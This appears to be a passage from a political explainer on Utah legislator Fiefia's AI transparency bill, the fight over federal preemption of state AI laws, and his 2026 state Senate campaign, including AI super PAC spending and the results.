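Fiefia argues to fellow Republicans that a party believing in states' rights should still believe in them when its own president is in office. Others in the party share his irritation. After the White House pressed lawmakers in more Republican-led states, one lawmaker complained to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) in April about "unelected bureaucrats weighing in on issues they shouldn't be."

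Believing in states' rights does not settle which matters belong to the states, which is a problem for this argument. The Constitution lets Congress regulate interstate commerce, and a Republican can want local control of schools and a national rule for AI models without contradiction. Governor Spencer Cox has defended states' right to protect children from AI. Gehrke (2026), in *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection*, reported that Cox called on Congress in September to create a national framework with whistleblower protection and mandatory safety reports, both of which were in Fiefia's bill.

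Fiefia accepts part of the case for federal authority. He said on the panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep control over children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud. But the public safety plans in HB 286 cover catastrophic risks, few of which would be confined to Utah. He may mean that states should address these risks until Congress acts, which would make his position consistent.

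Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act makes nearly the same distinction. The July text, U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), bars states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting, or transparency about catastrophic risk. The ban has no end date, so Fiefia's remark about three years fits the June draft better. Another clause preserves state laws that specifically protect minors. If Congress passed this text, Utah could not enforce the public safety plans or catastrophic incident reporting rules in a bill like HB 286. The child protection plans would probably survive, and so might the whistleblower rights, which Section 9 does not mention.

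The sponsors want "a single, clear national standard", as Trahan put it in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Trahan has since moved toward giving states more authority. According to Broadband Breakfast, a summary she released on November 19 describes federal rules that would serve as a minimum, leaving more protective state laws in place. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, made a similar argument on the panel, saying Congress should match the strongest protections that states have passed.

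Fiefia plans to bring his bill back in the 2027 session, and it may be stricter. He told the panel that Utah lawmakers are considering mandatory audits and ways to prevent conflicts of interest when a company chooses and pays its own auditor. Schruers replied that lawmakers first have to define what an audit would measure. HB 286 only required companies to describe how they use outside evaluators, so mandatory audits would move Fiefia further from the "just tell us" approach. Audits are also among the areas where the July text of Section 9(b) would bar states from legislating.

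## The 2026 Senate race and what it says about AI as an issue

Fiefia will bring his AI bill back as a senator. At the end of December 2025, two days before candidates could start filing, he announced that he would give up his House seat after one term and challenge Dan McCay in Senate District 18. McCay had been in the Legislature since 2012 and in the Senate since 2019. Fiefia said in his launch video, quoted in KSL's *This Utah Republican is challenging a longtime GOP lawmaker*, that he had taken on "one of the biggest fights Big Tech has ever seen" in his first session and won. He presumably meant the Digital Choice Act, which had not yet taken effect.

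Fiefia entered the race before he introduced the AI Transparency Act and about six weeks before the White House publicly opposed it. He was therefore not running in response to that dispute, though it later became part of his campaign.

McCay had said he would retire if his wife, Tawnee, became mayor of Riverton in November 2025, because voters worried about too much power in one household. She lost, and he announced his reelection campaign on the same day that Fiefia entered the race. In KSL's *2 sitting GOP lawmakers battle each other in Utah Senate primary*, McCay said Fiefia had earlier agreed to endorse him. Fiefia said he had decided to run at the last moment, which is compatible with McCay's account.

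### The convention

Fiefia, McCay and Tracie Halvorsen sought the Republican nomination at the party's convention on April 25, 2026. Fiefia won nearly 59% of the delegates, short of the 60% that would have made him the convention's only nominee, so the top two candidates went on to a primary. If Fiefia had reached 60%, McCay could have got on the primary ballot only by collecting voters' signatures, the other route that Utah law allows.

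Fiefia won nearly 59% of the delegates against a sitting senator, a strong result, especially ten weeks after the White House had condemned his bill. He had won 83% in his 2024 House race, but that was for an open seat. Delegates are party activists, and most of them were evidently willing to back a Republican who had defied a Republican president.

### Technology on the campaign trail

A week before the convention, the Associated Press described Fiefia meeting about a dozen Republican activists on a back deck in Riverton. The group discussed dwindling water supplies, fraud by illegal immigrants and chemtrails that evening, but Fiefia wanted to start with AI. He joked that it must seem like all he talked about, then told them "it's going to be our biggest fight."

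His audience was curious, but it wasn't clear that he had persuaded them. Brett Young, a structural engineer, wondered whether people should fear AI or whether it would improve their lives. Others asked about defying the president. Fiefia answered that he agreed with much of what Trump says on taxes but that the administration wanted "zero regulations on AI." That was an exaggeration, because the White House's framework would allow some rules to protect children and copyrighted material.

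McCay and Fiefia disagreed about AI more directly than candidates in most state legislative primaries do. McCay said that fire, the wheel, cars and the internet "did not ruin society" and that he was "very skeptical of anyone trying to scare society into regulations."

Fiefia also campaigned on his career. As ballots went out, he told KSL that the Legislature needs members who understand technology. This is a broader claim than saying he saw how Google handled data, and it suited a year when Utah's biggest technology dispute was about land, water and electricity.

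That dispute concerned Stratos, a huge data center proposed for Box Elder County in northern Utah, with the television personality Kevin O'Leary among its backers. The Military Installation Development Authority, a state body chaired by Senate President Stuart Adams, voted to clear the way for the project and limit its taxes. Residents worried about water and energy prices. Fiefia called for officials to make decisions about data centers in the open, which leaves him free to support or oppose a particular project. He took a similar approach to AI developers, wanting to require them to publish their plans but not to get the state's permission to build.

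He campaigned on more than technology. After the primary he told The Salt Lake Tribune (*Utah voters have felt ignored for years*, 2026) that the issues he heard about most were affordability, "smart growth" and protecting children online. By November he was also listing parental rights and roads for his fast-growing district. Online safety connected his specialty to the rest of this platform. In *From Tonga to Utah's Capitol*, he argued that parents need help against "billion-dollar companies" to keep their children safe. Voters who cared about parental rights could agree with that even if they had no opinion on how developers test AI models.

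### Who paid for the campaigns

Two days before the convention, McCay was endorsed by Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The Hill's *Pro-AI network Leading the Future wades into first set of state legislative* (2026) reports that he was the only Utahn among the 18 Republicans on the network's first list of state legislative endorsements. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) describes the network as a $140 million operation whose main funders include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The network wants AI policy made in Washington, which gave it a reason to prefer McCay.

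Fiefia used this against his opponent. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that he "leaned into" criticizing AI super PACs and money from technology oligarchs.

Jenkins reported that more than $20 million in AI money had gone into state-level races, most of it from Meta and Google, but Utah was not among the eight states where that money was concentrated. The large sums in Utah went to congressional primaries. Deseret News (2026) counted more than $1.3 million, including nearly $880,000 from a pro-safety group for Representative Celeste Maloy and $450,000 from Think Big, a pro-industry PAC, for the Democrat Ben McAdams. The pro-safety group, led by former Utah congressman Chris Stewart, opposes federal efforts to freeze state AI laws, so Fiefia would have been a natural candidate for it to support.

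The State of Utah's disclosure website has the best record of who funded the District 18 campaigns. Candidates generally have to report a contribution within 31 days, or within seven business days during the month before a contested convention or election. Their reports would show whether technology companies or their executives gave directly to McCay, and whether AI safety donors gave to Fiefia. An independent group would report its spending in its own filings. Without those figures, there is good evidence that the AI industry's main political network preferred McCay, but not that it paid for a campaign to elect him.

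Fiefia said "the institutional money didn't come" because many organizations won't donate against an incumbent. He told RNZ Pacific, a New Zealand news service whose interview Samoa News republished, that he relied on community fundraising, especially among Polynesians in the area. He did start with some money, though. His 2024 House campaign raised nearly $80,000 more than it spent ($240,015 against $160,347), according to Ballotpedia.

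### The primary and the general election

Fiefia won the June 23 primary by 7,038 votes to 3,088, or 69.5% to 30.5%, according to the State of Utah's *June 23, 2026 Primary Election Statewide Canvass* (2026). He took about 70% in the Salt Lake County part of the district, where nearly all the votes were cast, and 68% in the small Utah County part. Jake Hunsaker won the Republican primary for the House seat Fiefia was leaving.

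In November he led Democrat A. Dane Anderson by about 55% to 45% in the preliminary count. KPCW's *Election results certified for Utah blue wave* (2026) reported that the state Board of Canvassers certified Utah's results on November 23. Fiefia became the first Tongan American elected to any state senate.

Fiefia's lead over Anderson was much narrower than his 28-point win in the 2024 House race, but the Senate district is larger, and Republicans did very badly nationally in 2026, a result Fiefia called "a bloodbath."

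### Did AI win him the seat?

Campaigning on AI may have helped Fiefia win. He talked about it constantly, took a position that his opponent rejected, and beat a well-established senator by 39 points. The Associated Press also cited a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which about 6 in 10 Republicans nationally wanted more government involvement in AI. After the primary, Fiefia said that protecting children "will always resonate with Utahns."

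But two other prominent Republican legislators lost that night to challengers who weren't known for AI policy. Adams lost to Stephanie Hollist, a former university attorney, and Representative Trevor Lee lost to Bob Stevenson, a county commissioner. McCay blamed gas and grocery prices, which he said had produced "a whole lot of frustration at incumbents." He also blamed his own bill, which put about $1 billion in subsidies toward bringing professional hockey to downtown Salt Lake City, well outside his district. Spencer Stokes, a lobbyist and political consultant, told The Salt Lake Tribune that McCay had lost conservatives by pushing to change the state flag.

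A losing candidate has reasons to blame the national mood, but Fiefia gave a similar explanation for his party's losses in November, when he told RNZ Pacific that "people voted with their pocketbooks." He credited his own primary win to "listening" and said residents had wanted a more accessible senator. Hollist said much the same about her race. Their explanation fits 2024 polling by the Utah Foundation, a nonpartisan research group, in which 71% of Utahns surveyed agreed that the state's politicians are too beholden to special interests and ignore the people's will.

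In the official results, 69.5% of Republican primary voters in District 18 chose someone other than the incumbent, McCay, compared with 65.9% in Adams's district, where two challengers split that share. If Fiefia's stand on AI won him many votes, it is surprising that McCay did only slightly worse than Adams, whose challengers had not taken that stand. But the Box Elder dispute had also led some voters to suspect Adams of corruption, which he denied. This rough comparison therefore can't measure the effect of AI.

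General anger at incumbents does not fully explain McCay's loss either, because other Republican incumbents won the same night. Representatives Blake Moore and Celeste Maloy won their congressional primaries with 56.7% and 65.7%, and Jordan Teuscher, a state House member from nearby South Jordan, won his primary. McCay's record on hockey and the flag gave Republican voters local reasons to remove him, and Fiefia was a credible replacement.

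The AI industry's own PACs also acted as though AI did not sway voters. Researchers cited by Jenkins found that most of the PACs' ads did not discuss it. The New York congressional primary that Alex Bores narrowly lost was the best-known AI contest of the time, but it is weak evidence of whether the issue sways voters because the winner, Micah Lasher, had cosponsored Bores's AI safety law.

Pollsters could separate these explanations by asking District 18's Republican primary voters what they knew about Fiefia's AI bill, the hockey subsidy and the flag before asking why they voted as they did. Polls from before and after the White House memo would be better still, because they would show whether the fight gained him support or only publicity. November's precinct results could show whether Fiefia got more votes than other Republicans on the same ballots. If the extra votes came mainly from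 independents and Democrats, the AI explanation would look stronger, though being a new face could also have won him those votes.

The race shows that defying the White House on AI did not ruin Fiefia with Republican voters. Axios drew a similarly limited conclusion from the June primaries, that challenging the industry "isn't proving politically toxic." The result could matter to legislators in other Republican states who have faced White House pressure, even if AI was only a small part of why Fiefia won.

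### The Senate he joins

The Senate's top two Republicans will both be gone when Fiefia arrives in January 2027. Adams lost his primary, and Kirk Cullimore, the majority leader, conceded to Democrat Shana Anderson, according to KSL's *Cullimore concedes Utah Senate race to Democrat*. Evan Vickers, a pharmacist from Cedar City, will succeed Adams as president. Gehrke (2026) reported in *Blue wave propels southern Utah leader to Senate’s most powerful role* that Vickers has led on medical cannabis, pharmacy issues, professional licensing and wildfire policy. That record is little guide to how he would treat an AI bill. Don Ipson, a Republican colleague, described Vickers as a leader who also gives the minority party a voice.

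Cullimore's defeat could help or hurt Fiefia. Cullimore had objected to regulating AI developers, but he carried Fiefia's companion chatbot bill in the Senate. Fiefia can now sponsor his bills there himself, but he adds only one vote in a chamber where the chatbot bill fell three votes short.

The election broke the Republican supermajority in the Legislature for the first time in decades, according to KSL's *Utah board votes unanimously to certify the midterm election results*. Democratic gains could help Fiefia's bills if Utah's Democrats, like Democrats nationally, are more favorable to AI regulation than Republicans are.

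His committee posts will affect how much he can do for those bills. The Senate president assigns members to committees, so Vickers can decide whether Fiefia gets the direct role in technology policy that he lacked in the House. "The chamber may change, but the issues and my focus won't," Fiefia told Axios after the primary. His broader priorities are still affordability, growth and parental rights, but his clearest plan for 2027 is to revive the AI Transparency Act, possibly with mandatory audits. The bill died in the House in 2026 and must still pass there, and he will now need a House member to carry it.
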